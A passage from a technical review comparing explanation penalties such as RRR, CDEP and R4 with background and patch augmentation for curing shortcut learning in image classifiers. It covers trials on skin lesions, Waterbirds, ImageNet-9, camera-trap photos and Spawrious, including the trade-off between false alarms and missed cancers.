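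Friedrich and colleagues also point out that they trained CDEP without a pretrained network, to keep the comparison fair, and suggest that this hurt its performance on both the digits and the skin lesions. This explanation is unconvincing for the digits, because Rieger and colleagues used a pretrained network only for the skin lesions. Both groups used a small standard network for the digits, and neither group mentions pretraining it.

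The range of λ is a more likely cause. Friedrich and colleagues found that CDEP's explanation loss was very small and needed a large multiplier. They chose a λ of 1,000,000 for both datasets, the highest value they tried, so a higher one might have worked better. Heo and colleagues tried values only up to 1,000. If their explanation loss was on a similar scale, the penalty was too weak to have much effect, which would explain why their result looks like ordinary training. But CDEP must have had some effect in their experiments, because adding it to PGD-Ex raised average accuracy from 67.6% to 84.8%. The scale of the loss may also differ between implementations, since Rieger and colleagues got good results with λ no higher than 10,000.

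CDEP's success on the small square may also have had little to do with the square itself. Friedrich and colleagues got nearly the same improvement on the digits when the masks marked an arbitrary region instead. CDEP may have acted mainly as a general regularizer. That would be enough when the network can ignore the corners, but it would be less effective on clothes and useless when the decoy fills half the picture. Testing CDEP on the half-picture decoy with λ up to 1,000,000, once with correct masks and once with arbitrary ones, would help show which explanation is right.

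## Results on skin-lesion images

Gains on skin lesions are harder to interpret than gains on decoy digits. Several corrections reduce false alarms on benign lesions but also cause models to miss more cancers, and the trials give conflicting results about which methods help.

### Why the groups matter

In the ISIC collection that Rieger and colleagues prepared, coloured patches appear in about half of the benign images and in none of the cancerous ones. This makes three groups: benign with a patch, benign without a patch, and cancerous. A network that has learned to use the patches classifies lesions with patches as benign, which is always correct in this collection. It also classifies too many benign lesions without patches as cancerous.

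Overall accuracy on a random test set hides most of the difference between images with and without patches. An uncorrected network trained by Heo and colleagues correctly classified 96.5% of benign images with a patch, 55.9% of benign images without one, and 79.6% of cancerous images. Weighted by each group's share of the full collection, these scores give an overall accuracy of about 77%. Excluding the images with patches lowers it to about 60%. That 60% could result from many false alarms or many missed cancers, and only separate scores for benign and cancerous images can distinguish the two.

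The distinction matters because the two errors have very different consequences. Rieger and colleagues give the decision whether to take a biopsy as an example of how a doctor might use such a classifier. In that setting, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary biopsy of a harmless lesion, while a missed cancer may go untreated and spread. None of these trials quantifies the difference in harm, so readers have to weigh the errors themselves.

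### A pretrained network in 2019

Rieger and colleagues used VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. They retrained only its last, fully connected layers and weighted the loss so that the two classes counted equally.

They report two scores. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random cancerous image a higher cancer score than a random benign one. It doesn't depend on the threshold above which the network calls a lesion cancerous. F1 does depend on the threshold:

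F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of cancers found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cancers. At an F1 of 0.6, finding one more cancer raises the score about as much as avoiding 2.3 false alarms.

| Training | AUC, no patches in test | F1, no patches in test | AUC, all test images | F1, all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
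| Ordinary, without the training images that have patches | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR (input gradients) | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP (relevance scores) | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP has the best score in every column, but its lead over ordinary training is small. Discarding the training images with patches achieves more than half of CDEP's gain in F1. This removes half of the benign images, but it requires only a list of which images have patches, not masks. CDEP's lead over this method is 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1, which is close to the smallest difference that three runs can detect, given standard deviations of up to 0.006 and 0.012. The trial did not compare CDEP with augmentation.

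RRR did much worse than ordinary training, and Rieger and colleagues concluded that penalising gradients impedes the learning of relevant features. But the method needed so much memory that they had to use batches of 16 images, training broke down at any learning rate above 0.00001, and they could not search widely for better settings. RRR also lost seven points of AUC on the full test set, where the patch is still a helpful cue, so the network seems to have trained badly in general.

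The AUC figures also suggest that lesions with patches are easier to classify, even for a network that doesn't use the patch. The network trained without any patches has an AUC of 0.88 on images without patches and 0.93 on all images. Since about half of the benign images have patches, it must score a benign image with a patch below a cancerous one about 98% of the time. Heo and colleagues suggest this is because the images with patches are consistently at a smaller scale. An unfamiliar patch might also lower the cancer score. High accuracy on images with patches therefore doesn't show that a network uses the patch.

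### No gain on ISIC 2019

In 2022, Friedrich and colleagues also used a pretrained VGG16, but on the ISIC 2019 collection, and they included randomised copies. They tested each network on two sets with the same malignant images. The benign images had no patches in one set and at least one patch each in the other.

| Method | Accuracy without patches (%) | Accuracy with patches (%) |
|---|---|---|
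| Ordinary training | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 93.0 ± 0.3 |
| RRR | 88.1 ± 0.4 | 94.2 ± 0.3 |
| RRR-G (activation maps) | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 92.3 ± 0.3 |
| RBR (influence functions) | 80.3 ± 5.6 | 94.5 ± 1.4 |
| CDEP | 87.9 ± 0.5 | 92.3 ± 0.3 |
| HINT (reward for the right region) | 87.7 ± 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.2 |
| Randomised copies (CE) | 87.5 ± 0.5 | 92.6 ± 0.2 |

No method was more accurate than the uncorrected network on images without patches, and only RBR was clearly less accurate. The penalties did have some effect on the networks, since they made heatmaps less active on the patches.

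This test could hardly have shown an improvement, because the uncorrected network scored only 4.6 points higher on the set with patches than on the set without. If the two sets have a similar mix of classes, a correction that made benign lesions without patches as easy to classify as those with patches would gain only that much. The realistic maximum is lower if lesions with patches are easier to classify for other reasons. The difference between the two benign groups is roughly 6 points, compared with 41 for the small network that Heo and colleagues trained from scratch, so the pretrained network apparently relied much less on the patches even before any correction.

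Pooled accuracy also doesn't show how well a network does on benign and malignant lesions separately. If about 81% of the test images without patches are benign, as in the earlier collection, a network could score 88.4% by getting 95% of benign and 60% of malignant lesions right, or by getting 90% and 82% right. A correction could move a network from the first combination to the second, which most doctors would welcome, without changing the score. A program that called every lesion benign would score about 81%, slightly more than RBR.

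Dark corners, which appear when the round view of a skin microscope does not fill the frame, could also have hidden a gain. Friedrich and colleagues suspected that these corners were a second confounder, and the corners stood out in a Grad-CAM heatmap from a network trained with RRR. The test set excluded only images with patches, so a network could switch from patches to corners and still score just as well.

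The published evidence about the dark corners is one example heatmap, and the same paper found that different explanation methods often contradict each other. Nobody in that trial measured how well the corners predict the diagnosis. Later work makes the suspicion about them more plausible. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, note that rulers and skin markers often appear beside malignant lesions in ISIC 2019. They added a black circle like a microscope's edge to some of the melanoma images, and their networks learned to rely on it. RRR and three methods that act on internal activations reduced this reliance, but Pahde and colleagues did not compare them with augmentation.

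### Fewer false alarms, more missed cancers

Heo and colleagues reported results for each group separately in 2023. They trained a small network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers from scratch, and averaged three runs. The last column below, which is not in their paper, averages the accuracies on benign images without a patch and on cancerous images. A network can't tell these two groups apart by the patch.

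| Method | Benign, no patch (%) | Benign, patch (%) | Cancerous (%) | Worst group (%) | Average of the two groups without patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 55.9 ± 2.3 | 96.5 ± 2.4 | 79.6 ± 6.6 | 55.9 ± 2.3 | 67.8 |
| RRR | 67.1 ± 4.8 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 63.2 ± 11.3 | 60.2 ± 7.4 | 65.2 |
| CDEP | 72.1 ± 5.4 | 98.9 ± 0.7 | 62.2 ± 4.7 | 60.9 ± 3.0 | 67.2 |
| Added noise (Avg-Ex) | 62.3 ± 11.7 | 97.8 ± 0.8 | 71.0 ± 16.7 | 55.2 ± 6.6 | 66.7 |
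| Worst-case search (PGD-Ex) | 65.4 ± 5.4 | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 71.7 ± 6.7 | 64.4 ± 4.3 | 68.6 |
| Worst-case bounds (IBP-Ex) | 68.4 ± 3.4 | 98.5 ± 1.0 | 67.7 ± 4.8 | 64.2 ± 1.2 | 68.1 |

Every correction raised average accuracy on benign lesions without a patch and lowered it on cancerous ones. CDEP gained 16 points on the benign lesions and lost 17 on the cancers, while RRR gained 11 and lost 16. PGD-Ex had the best trade-off, gaining 9.5 points and losing 7.9, though that loss could be due to chance.

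The last column barely changes, and no method beats ordinary training by as much as one point. The corrected networks mostly just classify fewer lesions as cancerous, and are not noticeably better at telling cancers from benign lesions without patches. A user can get the same effect without any masks by raising the threshold on the uncorrected network. Such a shift can raise worst-group accuracy by making the two error rates more equal. Heo and colleagues did not report results for ordinary training with an adjusted threshold, which might well have matched the corrections.

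The claim that worst-case training beats the penalties here is also weaker than it looks. PGD-Ex leads RRR by 4.2 points on the worst group, but RRR's result has a standard deviation of 7.4 points over three runs. IBP-Ex's lead of 3.3 points over CDEP is somewhat firmer. Noise is the least reliable method, because its accuracy on cancers varied by about 17 points from run to run.

Among 1,000 lesions without patches, split into 809 benign and 191 cancerous to match the collection's proportions, CDEP would raise about 131 fewer false alarms than ordinary training but miss 33 more cancers. It would therefore avoid about four false alarms for each additional missed cancer. The figure is about three for RRR, four for IBP-Ex and five for PGD-Ex. At these thresholds, the uncorrected network is preferable to all four methods if a missed cancer is considered worse than five unnecessary biopsies.

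Whether the PGD-Ex network is acceptable depends on how common cancer is among the patients. If only 5% of lesions were cancerous, it might be acceptable, because it would avoid about 23 false alarms for each additional missed cancer. Worst-group accuracy doesn't reflect this, since it doesn't depend on how common each group is or how harmful errors in that group are.

### Painting over the patches

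When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches in benign images, accuracy fell to 62.2% for PGD-Ex and 81.6% for IBP-Ex. These results vary too much to rank the two methods, but comparing them with accuracy on benign lesions that never had a patch is useful.

For PGD-Ex, that accuracy is 65.4%, close to the 62.2% on the painted images. The patch therefore seems to explain nearly all of this network's advantage on images with patches. Worst-case training had not removed the shortcut, even though the mask covered the patch as intended. IBP-Ex did better on the painted images than on lesions that never had a patch (68.4%), as one would expect if the painted images are easier to classify regardless of the patch.

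Heo and colleagues attribute the difference to the search in PGD-Ex, which can miss the worst change, whereas the bounds in IBP-Ex always cover it. They did not run this test on RRR or CDEP alone, so it can't show whether penalties work better than augmentation.

A further test would add coloured patches to images of cancerous lesions and measure how often a model then classifies them as benign. This is the more dangerous error, and it cannot be measured on the original images. Pahde and colleagues describe copying an artefact onto images that lack it for this kind of purpose, but none of the ISIC trials of penalties and augmentation described here did this with the coloured patches.

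### Why CDEP's results differ

CDEP performed best in Rieger and colleagues' experiments, made no difference in Friedrich and colleagues', and did worse than worst-case training in Heo and colleagues'. Heo and colleagues attribute their weaker result to using a network without pretraining and to measuring worst-group accuracy instead of AUC and F1.

The change of metric explains much of the difference. In the 2023 trial, CDEP's network classified few lesions as cancerous, which lowers worst-group accuracy but would not by itself affect AUC. With a lower threshold, it would have missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms. Its worst-group accuracy might then have been several points higher, since its accuracies on cancerous and benign lesions without patches average 67.2%.

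Pretraining could matter too. Rieger and colleagues froze the early layers, so CDEP trained only the last layers to ignore patches and could not damage the filters that detect edges and textures. In a small network trained from scratch, the penalty affects every filter while the network is still learning what a lesion looks like. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running CDEP on the same images with a pretrained network and with one trained from scratch. Friedrich and colleagues also used a pretrained VGG16 and found no gain in pooled accuracy, so pretraining alone does not guarantee one.

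Reports conflict on whether CDEP beats RRR on skin lesions, but the three trials together are consistent with the two being about equally good. Heo and colleagues write that CDEP failed to surpass RRR, but their worst-group accuracies are nearly the same, at 60.9% for CDEP and 60.2% for RRR. They report a lower average for CDEP, 73.4% against 76.4%, but the 73.4% is probably an error because CDEP's three group accuracies average 77.7%. (IBP-Ex has a similar discrepancy, with a reported average of 75.1% and group accuracies that average 78.2%.) In the 2019 trial, CDEP's large lead came mostly from RRR's collapse. Friedrich and colleagues later trained RRR with the same architecture and batch size of 16, and it came within 0.3 points of ordinary training.

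### Newer penalties in 2025

In 2025, *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* tested the R4 penalties on the same three groups. It again used a small network, with three convolutional and two fully connected layers.

| Method | Average over groups (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 82.0 ± 0.1 | 51.7 ± 3.1 |
| RRR | 72.5 ± 0.9 | 63.0 ± 4.1 |
| RRR with smoothed gradients | 86.2 ± 1.4 | 64.6 ± 10.5 |
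| IBP-Ex | 82.8 ± 1.7 | 69.6 ± 11.7 |
| Rand-R4 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 78.2 ± 4.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 85.7 ± 1.2 | 66.7 ± 1.9 |
| Cert-R4 | 85.4 ± 1.3 | 71.5 ± 9.2 |

Rand-R4, the version based on random sampling, scores highest on both measures. On decoy digits, with a shallower network, Cert-R4 was the best version. The results for Cert-R4 and IBP-Ex vary so much between runs that it is uncertain which does better on the worst group.

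The paper does not report accuracy for each group, but the averages allow a rough check for the trade-off between errors found in 2023. If ordinary training, IBP-Ex and Rand-R4 all classified about 99% of the benign images with patches correctly, their average accuracy on the other two groups would be about 74%, 75% and 81% respectively. IBP-Ex would then again have done little more than balance the two kinds of error, whereas Rand-R4 would have made the network better at recognising cancer. That would make Rand-R4 the first correction in these trials to show a clear improvement of this kind on ISIC, but confirming it would require the accuracy for each group.

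RRR raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points but lowered the average by almost 10. Since its average was 72.5% and no group scored below 63.0%, no group can have scored above about 92%. RRR must therefore have lost accuracy even on benign lesions with patches, where Heo and colleagues found 99%. The paper attributes the loss to RRR making the network insensitive to the whole image. The paper measured how widely the gradient could vary when the input changed slightly. In the masked region, this range was 0.42 for ordinary training and 0.0017 for RRR. But the ratio of the range in the masked region to the range in the rest of the image hardly changed, from 0.93 for ordinary training to 0.84 for RRR, so the penalty had reduced the network's sensitivity to the lesion almost as much as its sensitivity to the patch.

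The same paper built a more controlled test from another set of skin images, DermMNIST, by adding a small coloured patch to a corner of every image. The patch's colour matches the label in training but is unrelated to it in testing. Ordinary training scored 50.3% on average, no better than guessing between two classes. RRR, the original gradient penalty, reached 68.4%, and IBP-Ex, which uses worst-case training, reached 68.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Cert-R4, a more robust penalty, reached 78.2%, six points more than the next best method, Adv-R4.

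## Results on Waterbirds and other background benchmarks

When the confounder is the whole background of a photograph, augmentation can do much better than an explanation penalty or worse than no correction at all, depending on how the removed part of the image is filled. The main evidence is a 2021 study by Chang and colleagues, who tested both methods on three sets of photographs and found that a different approach performed best on each.

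### Waterbirds

Waterbirds combines birds from one photo collection with scenes from another. In the training set, landbirds usually appear in front of bamboo or broadleaf forest and waterbirds in front of an ocean or a lake. There are 240 exceptions, of which 184 are landbirds on water. Chang and colleagues split the balanced test set into two halves of 2,897 images each, one with matching backgrounds ("Original") and one with swapped backgrounds ("Flip"). They used a variant of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, and averaged the results of three runs.

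| Training | Matched (%) | Swapped (%) | Change on swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4 ± 0.1 | 76.1 ± 0.4 | – |
| Input-gradient penalty (Sal) | 98.4 ± 0.1 | 77.6 ± 0.9 | +1.5 |
| Bird removed, GAN inpainting | 95.2 ± 0.1 | 85.6 ± 0.3 | +9.5 |
| Bird removed, grey | 96.0 ± 1.8 | 81.9 ± 4.9 | +5.8 |
| Bird removed, tiled background | 96.1 ± 1.1 | 81.6 ± 3.6 | +5.5 |
| Bird removed, random values | 98.1 ± 0.1 | 73.2 ± 1.2 | −2.9 |
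| Bird removed, shuffled pixels | 98.1 ± 0.1 | 71.7 ± 0.6 | −4.4 |
| Random background | 98.4 ± 0.2 | 80.7 ± 0.2 | +4.6 |
| Shuffled background | 98.4 ± 0.0 | 79.6 ± 0.5 | +3.5 |
| Adversarial background (FGSM) | 98.2 ± 0.1 | 69.3 ± 1.5 | −6.8 |

The penalty added 1.5 points on swapped backgrounds, which could be chance with only three runs. Label smoothing, a general technique that trains a network to be slightly less certain of every label, added 2.6 points without any masks. Inpainting and random backgrounds beat the penalty by much more than the variation between runs. It is less certain that the grey and tiled fills beat it, because their accuracy varied so much between runs. Three fills left the network worse than ordinary training did, although anyone with the same balanced validation images would have noticed this.

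The explanation penalty scores 6 points higher than augmentation that replaces the bird with shuffled pixels, but 8 points lower than augmentation that uses inpainting. A trial with only one form of augmentation could therefore have favored either method, depending on which form it used.

Inpainting lowered accuracy on matched backgrounds from 98.4% to 95.2%. Its gain on swapped images outweighs this loss only if more than about a quarter of the photographs in use have the unusual background. If the share stayed at 5%, as in training, overall accuracy would fall from 97.3% to 94.7%. Randomising the background gained about half as much on swapped images without lowering accuracy on matched ones, so it is the safer choice for someone who doesn't know how common unusual backgrounds will be.

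Accuracy on the swapped half can mislead, because 77.8% of those images show landbirds, so a program that always answered "landbird" would score slightly higher than the penalised network. The trained networks clearly don't do this, since they classify about 98% of the matched images correctly. But their scores on the swapped half are weak evidence of how well they classify waterbirds on land, which are usually the hardest group.

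Roder and Schweighofer (2026) fill this gap for augmentation in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. They re-ran Chang and colleagues' method with both kinds of edited image, one with a changed background and one without the bird. Over five runs with a pretrained ResNet-50, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 85.7% and average accuracy from 93.6% to 95.7%, so the improvement is not just a shift towards answering "landbird".

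The paper's own method, AutoBackSwap, trains a small detector to find the birds, inpaints the hole each bird leaves, and pastes every bird onto a background from another image. Its worst-group accuracy was more than two points above the 90.7% of the next best method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which needs background labels but no masks. AutoBackSwap has an advantage on this benchmark because the test images are also made by pasting cut-out birds onto scenes.

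Spawrious is a better check on this point, because a diffusion model generated each image as a whole. The images show four dog breeds on six backgrounds. In one group of tasks, each breed appears on its own background in 90% of its training images and on a shared background in the rest, and the test images pair breeds and backgrounds in new combinations. Worst-group accuracy in Roder and Schweighofer's trial was as follows:

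| Spawrious task | Ordinary training (%) | Chang and colleagues' edits (%) | AutoBackSwap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89.1 | 93.3 | 88.9 |
| Medium | 34.5 | 70.4 | 72.5 |
| Hard | 71.7 | 74.9 | 81.4 |

Background edits can work well on images that are not cut-and-paste composites, but the gain ranges from nothing to 38 points. Roder and Schweighofer did not test an explanation penalty in their trial.

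### When the fill matters

Roder and Schweighofer also found that the choice of fill for the removed region made little difference. Inpainting beat shuffled pixels and the image's average colour by only about two points of worst-group accuracy, though a constant colour and random noise did somewhat worse. In Chang and colleagues' trial, accuracy on swapped backgrounds varied by 14 points across the five fills used to replace a removed bird.

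The likely reason is that, in Chang and colleagues' trial, visible holes appear only in images with the opposite label. A network can therefore predict the label from the background and reverse that prediction when a hole is present. This rule also fits 95% of the original images. Test images contain no holes, so the network would predict from the background alone.

In AutoBackSwap, every training image contains a bird and has that bird's true label. Traces of a filled hole appear with both classes, so a model can't use them to predict the label, and a crude fill does little harm.

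The grey fill raised accuracy by 5.8 points on average, even though a grey patch is as easy to spot as a noisy one, so visible holes can't be the whole explanation. The large spread in the grey-fill results would fit a network that finds the reversal rule in only some runs, but Chang and colleagues published only means and standard deviations. Shuffled pixels keep the bird's colours, so training also links a waterbird's colours to the label "landbird", which works against the real task.

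The adversarial background changes neither the bird nor the label, so it failed for another reason. Training uses the true label to compute the adversarial step, so the model may be able to infer the label from the resulting pattern.

### ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 by grouping ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, with 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. They added no confounder to the training images, so the backgrounds correlate with the classes only as much as they do in ordinary photographs. For the test, they put each object on a background from its own class ("Mixed-Same"), a random other class ("Mixed-Rand") or the next class in the list ("Mixed-Next"). Chang and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. The last column below subtracts accuracy on Mixed-Next from accuracy on Mixed-Same. Both sets contain pasted objects, so the difference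 isolates the effect of a wrong background.

| Training | Original (%) | Mixed-Same (%) | Mixed-Next (%) | Loss from wrong background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 71.0 | 47.5 | 23.5 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 82.5 | 71.4 | 48.5 | 22.9 |
| Object removed, GAN inpainting | 80.5 | 68.7 | 50.0 | 18.7 |
| Object removed, tiled background | 81.9 | 58.8 | 45.9 | 12.9 |
| Shuffled background | 83.5 | 73.8 | 53.3 | 20.5 |
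| Random background | 83.2 | 73.9 | 53.0 | 20.9 |
| Adversarial background | 82.6 | 70.6 | 47.9 | 22.7 |

Training with shuffled backgrounds gave the highest accuracy on Mixed-Next, nearly 6 points above ordinary training, and also improved accuracy on unedited photographs. The penalty raised accuracy on Mixed-Next by 1 point, again within the variation between runs. Its λ was 0.0001, the smallest value tried, so this network differed little from an uncorrected one. A strong penalty, with a λ of 100, lowered accuracy on Mixed-Next to 45.9%.

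The network trained with shuffled backgrounds still lost 20.5 points from a wrong background, only 3 fewer than the uncorrected network. Most of its gain must therefore have come from recognising objects better. Chang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by measuring how much the predicted probability of the next class rises when the background comes from that class. It rose by 10.1 percentage points after ordinary training, 9.9 with the penalty, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 with inpainting. Inpainting thus reduced the network's reliance on backgrounds the most. Shuffling gave the highest accuracy, and they suggest it helps because it adds more training images that contain the object.

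Tiling has the smallest accuracy loss from a wrong background but the lowest accuracy on both mixed sets. This may be because the mixed images seem to use tiled backgrounds, while the training images with tiling were all labelled as not belonging to the class. The network would then have learned to treat tiling as evidence against the correct class. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy fell by 12 points on Mixed-Same but hardly changed on the original photographs. On Waterbirds, where the test backgrounds are not tiled, tiling was among the better fills.

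### Photographs from wildlife cameras

The Caltech Camera Traps images come from fixed cameras, triggered by motion or heat, at 20 locations in the American Southwest. The task is to identify 15 classes of animal. Chang and colleagues trained on 13,553 images and tested on 15,827 more from the same locations and 23,275 from new ones. The test images are unedited, which makes this the most realistic of the three benchmarks. Some animals are much more common than others, so the score is an AUC averaged over classes, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100.

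| Training | Known locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.1 ± 1.9 | 70.2 ± 1.2 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 86.6 ± 1.2 | 72.2 ± 1.1 |
| Adversarial background | 84.9 ± 2.1 | 71.9 ± 1.8 |
| Random background | 82.9 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 1.6 |
| Background from another class | 82.7 ± 1.7 | 70.8 ± 0.9 |
| Animal removed, random values | 85.7 ± 1.8 | 70.8 ± 2.7 |
| Animal removed, tiled background | 86.2 ± 1.6 | 70.4 ± 2.8 |
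| Animal removed, GAN inpainting | 84.4 ± 2.3 | 70.1 ± 2.1 |
| Animal removed, shuffled pixels | 84.2 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 1.5 |

The penalty scored higher on new locations than any single form of augmentation. But it beat the adversarial background by only 0.3 points, and its 2-point lead over ordinary training is only about twice the standard error. The result is better evidence that augmentation helped little here than that the penalty helped a lot.

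Chang and colleagues mention several factors that could have made augmentation less effective: the animals are small in the frame, the training set is small, and the inpainting network had not been trained on images from these cameras. Their results allow a partial test of each.

Poor inpainting can't be the main cause, since the grey, random and tiled fills don't use the inpainting network and did no better on new locations. Small animals could explain why removing them helped so little, because an image without its distant coyote looks almost the same as before but has a contradictory label. However, replacing the background also gained less than a point, even though it changes nearly the whole image when the animal is small.

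The size of the training set is a more plausible cause. Waterbirds has only about a third as many training images as the camera dataset, but Chang and colleagues used a pretrained network for Waterbirds and trained from scratch on the camera images. They also trained from scratch on ImageNet-9, where the benefit of augmentation grew with the number of annotated images. Repeating the camera trial with a pretrained network would test this explanation.

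The number of classes may also affect the gain from inpainting, which on unfamiliar backgrounds was 9.5 points with two classes, 2.5 with nine and zero with fifteen. Ruling out one of two classes identifies the correct one, but ruling out "coyote" in the fifteen-class dataset leaves fourteen possibilities. The three datasets differ in many other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive.

Some of the penalty's gain on the camera images could also be general regularisation that the uncorrected network lacked. Chang and colleagues used weight decay on the other two benchmarks but not on this one. An input-gradient penalty can smooth the whole network, and most of each camera image is background. The penalty gained more on known locations (4.5 points) than on new ones (2.0), which would be surprising if it had mainly reduced the network's reliance on the scenery. On the other hand, mixup, a general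 regulariser that blends pairs of training images, gained 2.9 points on known locations but lost almost a point on new ones. A run with weight decay, or with the penalty applied to every pixel, would help separate the effect of regularisation from that of reduced reliance on the scenery.

### Input gradients against activation maps

Chang and colleagues penalized input gradients in their trial. Two trials have compared this approach with penalizing a coarse activation map, and their results conflict. The activation map might seem better suited to Waterbirds because the background is so large.

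Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, trained on the standard version of Waterbirds, in which 95% of backgrounds match the bird type. Lacking hand-drawn masks, they used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, to find which parts of each photograph best matched the phrases "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird". This produced a 7 by 7 map of likely relevance, which they stretched to the size of the image. Their method, GALS, penalises the absolute input gradient at each pixel in proportion to the pixel's irrelevance on the map. Over ten runs with a pretrained ResNet-50, it raised worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to 76.5%. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and a better mask might well increase it.

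They then compared this penalty with two others, one on the Grad-CAM map of the network's last convolutional layer and one on the attention map that an attention branch network computes as part of classifying an image. Each score below is the average of landbird and waterbird accuracy on the validation images. The relevance maps came from two versions of CLIP.

| Penalty on | Maps from convolutional CLIP (%) | Maps from transformer CLIP (%) |
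|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 87.3 | 88.3 |
| Grad-CAM map | 84.4 | 87.2 |
| Built-in attention map | 86.1 | 86.9 |

Input gradients did best with both sets of maps. Their lead over Grad-CAM corresponds to 17 more correct waterbirds out of 266 with the convolutional maps, but only 3 more with the transformer maps. The results have no error bars, and Petryk and colleagues had used the validation images to choose settings. Changing the source of the maps affected the Grad-CAM penalty's results about as much as changing the penalty did, so the quality of the masks may matter more than the type of explanation.

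Activation maps may be unreliable, partly because each cell in the last layer of a ResNet-50 can receive input from the whole photograph, so the cells over the bird can still carry information about the forest.

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) found the reverse order in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. They used a harder version of Waterbirds, in which every training image's background matches its bird, and gave boxes around the bird for only 1% of the images. Their loss falls as more of the explanation's positive score lies inside the box. They applied it at either the input or the last layer, where the explanation is nearly the same as Grad-CAM.

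| ResNet-50, average of four runs | Waterbirds on land (%) | Landbirds on water (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 53.7 ± 2.1 | 39.6 ± 0.7 |
| Penalty at the input | 47.9 ± 3.5 | 42.4 ± 2.6 |
| Penalty at the last layer | 60.7 ± 5.5 | 56.1 ± 7.0 |

Rao and colleagues report waterbirds on land as the worst group, and the input penalty reduced accuracy on that group. In this network, however, accuracy was even lower for landbirds on water. The input penalty raised the lowest group accuracy by about 3 points, and the last-layer penalty raised it by about 16.

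On other photographs, they found that input-level explanations of an ordinary ResNet-50 are noisy, and they suggest that this noise makes the explanations hard to optimise. But for B-cos networks, whose explanations follow directly from their computations, the penalty raised accuracy on waterbirds on land more when applied at the input (from 43.4% to 56.1%) than at the last layer (to 53.1%).

The two trials differ in their masks, their loss, the share of images with masks and the strength of the confounder, so either ranking of the methods could be right for a given project. Trying both takes much less work than making the masks. Neither trial included edited images, and the nearest comparison on the standard dataset is indirect. GALS raised worst-group accuracy by 3.5 points, while Chang and colleagues' two kinds of edits together raised it by 10.8 in Roder and Schweighofer's trial. The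 starting points were similar and the type of network was the same. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the penalty because the edits used exact outlines of the birds.

### Background edits with newer models

These corrections are still needed, even with much larger pretrained models. In Roder and Schweighofer's trial, without any training on Waterbirds, CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%, and Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a vision-language model told to ignore the background, reached 70.6%. On the medium Spawrious task, CLIP scored 90.3%, more than any network trained for the task. Roder and Schweighofer attribute the Spawrious result partly to the many pictures of dogs in such models' training data.

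Background edits still help when one trains such a model further. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) pasted cut-out birds onto random scenes. They trained the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2, a more recent model of the same kind, to tell waterbirds from landbirds in these composites, then froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on the standard Waterbirds images. This was the control condition in their experiment, so it measures the effect of augmentation alone.

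| Training | CLIP, worst group (%) | SigLIP 2, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the original encoder | 61.6 ± 0.9 | 67.4 ± 1.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.6 ± 0.4 | 70.3 ± 0.6 |
| Random backgrounds, ordinary loss | 82.7 ± 3.6 | 88.3 ± 1.1 |
| Random backgrounds, alignment loss (BAP) | 92.1 ± 1.2 | 93.2 ± 0.9 |
| DFR | 91.3 ± 0.6 | 92.2 ± 0.5 |

Random backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning for CLIP and by 18 for SigLIP 2. Zaazou and Thomas's method, BAP, uses the same composites but a different loss. It averages the original encoder's output for one bird over many backgrounds, which cancels most of what is specific to any one scene. It then trains the encoder to produce this average for that bird on any background. BAP scored 5 to 9 points higher than random backgrounds, so the loss applied to edited images can matter as much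 as the edits. DFR came within a point of BAP without composites, but it needs examples of every combination of bird and background.

A mask can also help after training. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, removed the background cue from the input and raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 85.7%, averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Accuracy on matching backgrounds fell from 98.1% to 93.0%, a drop similar to that from inpainting in Chang and colleagues' trial. Their alternative, Evidence Reset, leaves the photograph unchanged and replaces the background's activations partway through the network with an estimate of what they would be without the cue. It reached 93.8% accuracy on the worst group and 97.2% on matching backgrounds. Evidence Reset needs a mask for every new photograph, whereas explanation penalties and edited training images need masks only during training.

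Scores from different papers are hard to combine, even on this one dataset, so a gain is meaningful only against the baseline in the same paper. Group DRO has a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% in Wang and Lu's paper and 82.2% in Roder and Schweighofer's, a larger difference than most of those between competing methods. Part of this difference may arise because Roder and Schweighofer chose when to stop training by plain validation accuracy, to avoid using background labels. The average accuracy of ordinary training is 96.8% for Wang and Lu, 93.6% for Roder and Schweighofer and 86.9% for Petryk and colleagues, although their worst-group figures are within 3 points of each other. Much of the difference in averages comes from how the papers weight the four groups.

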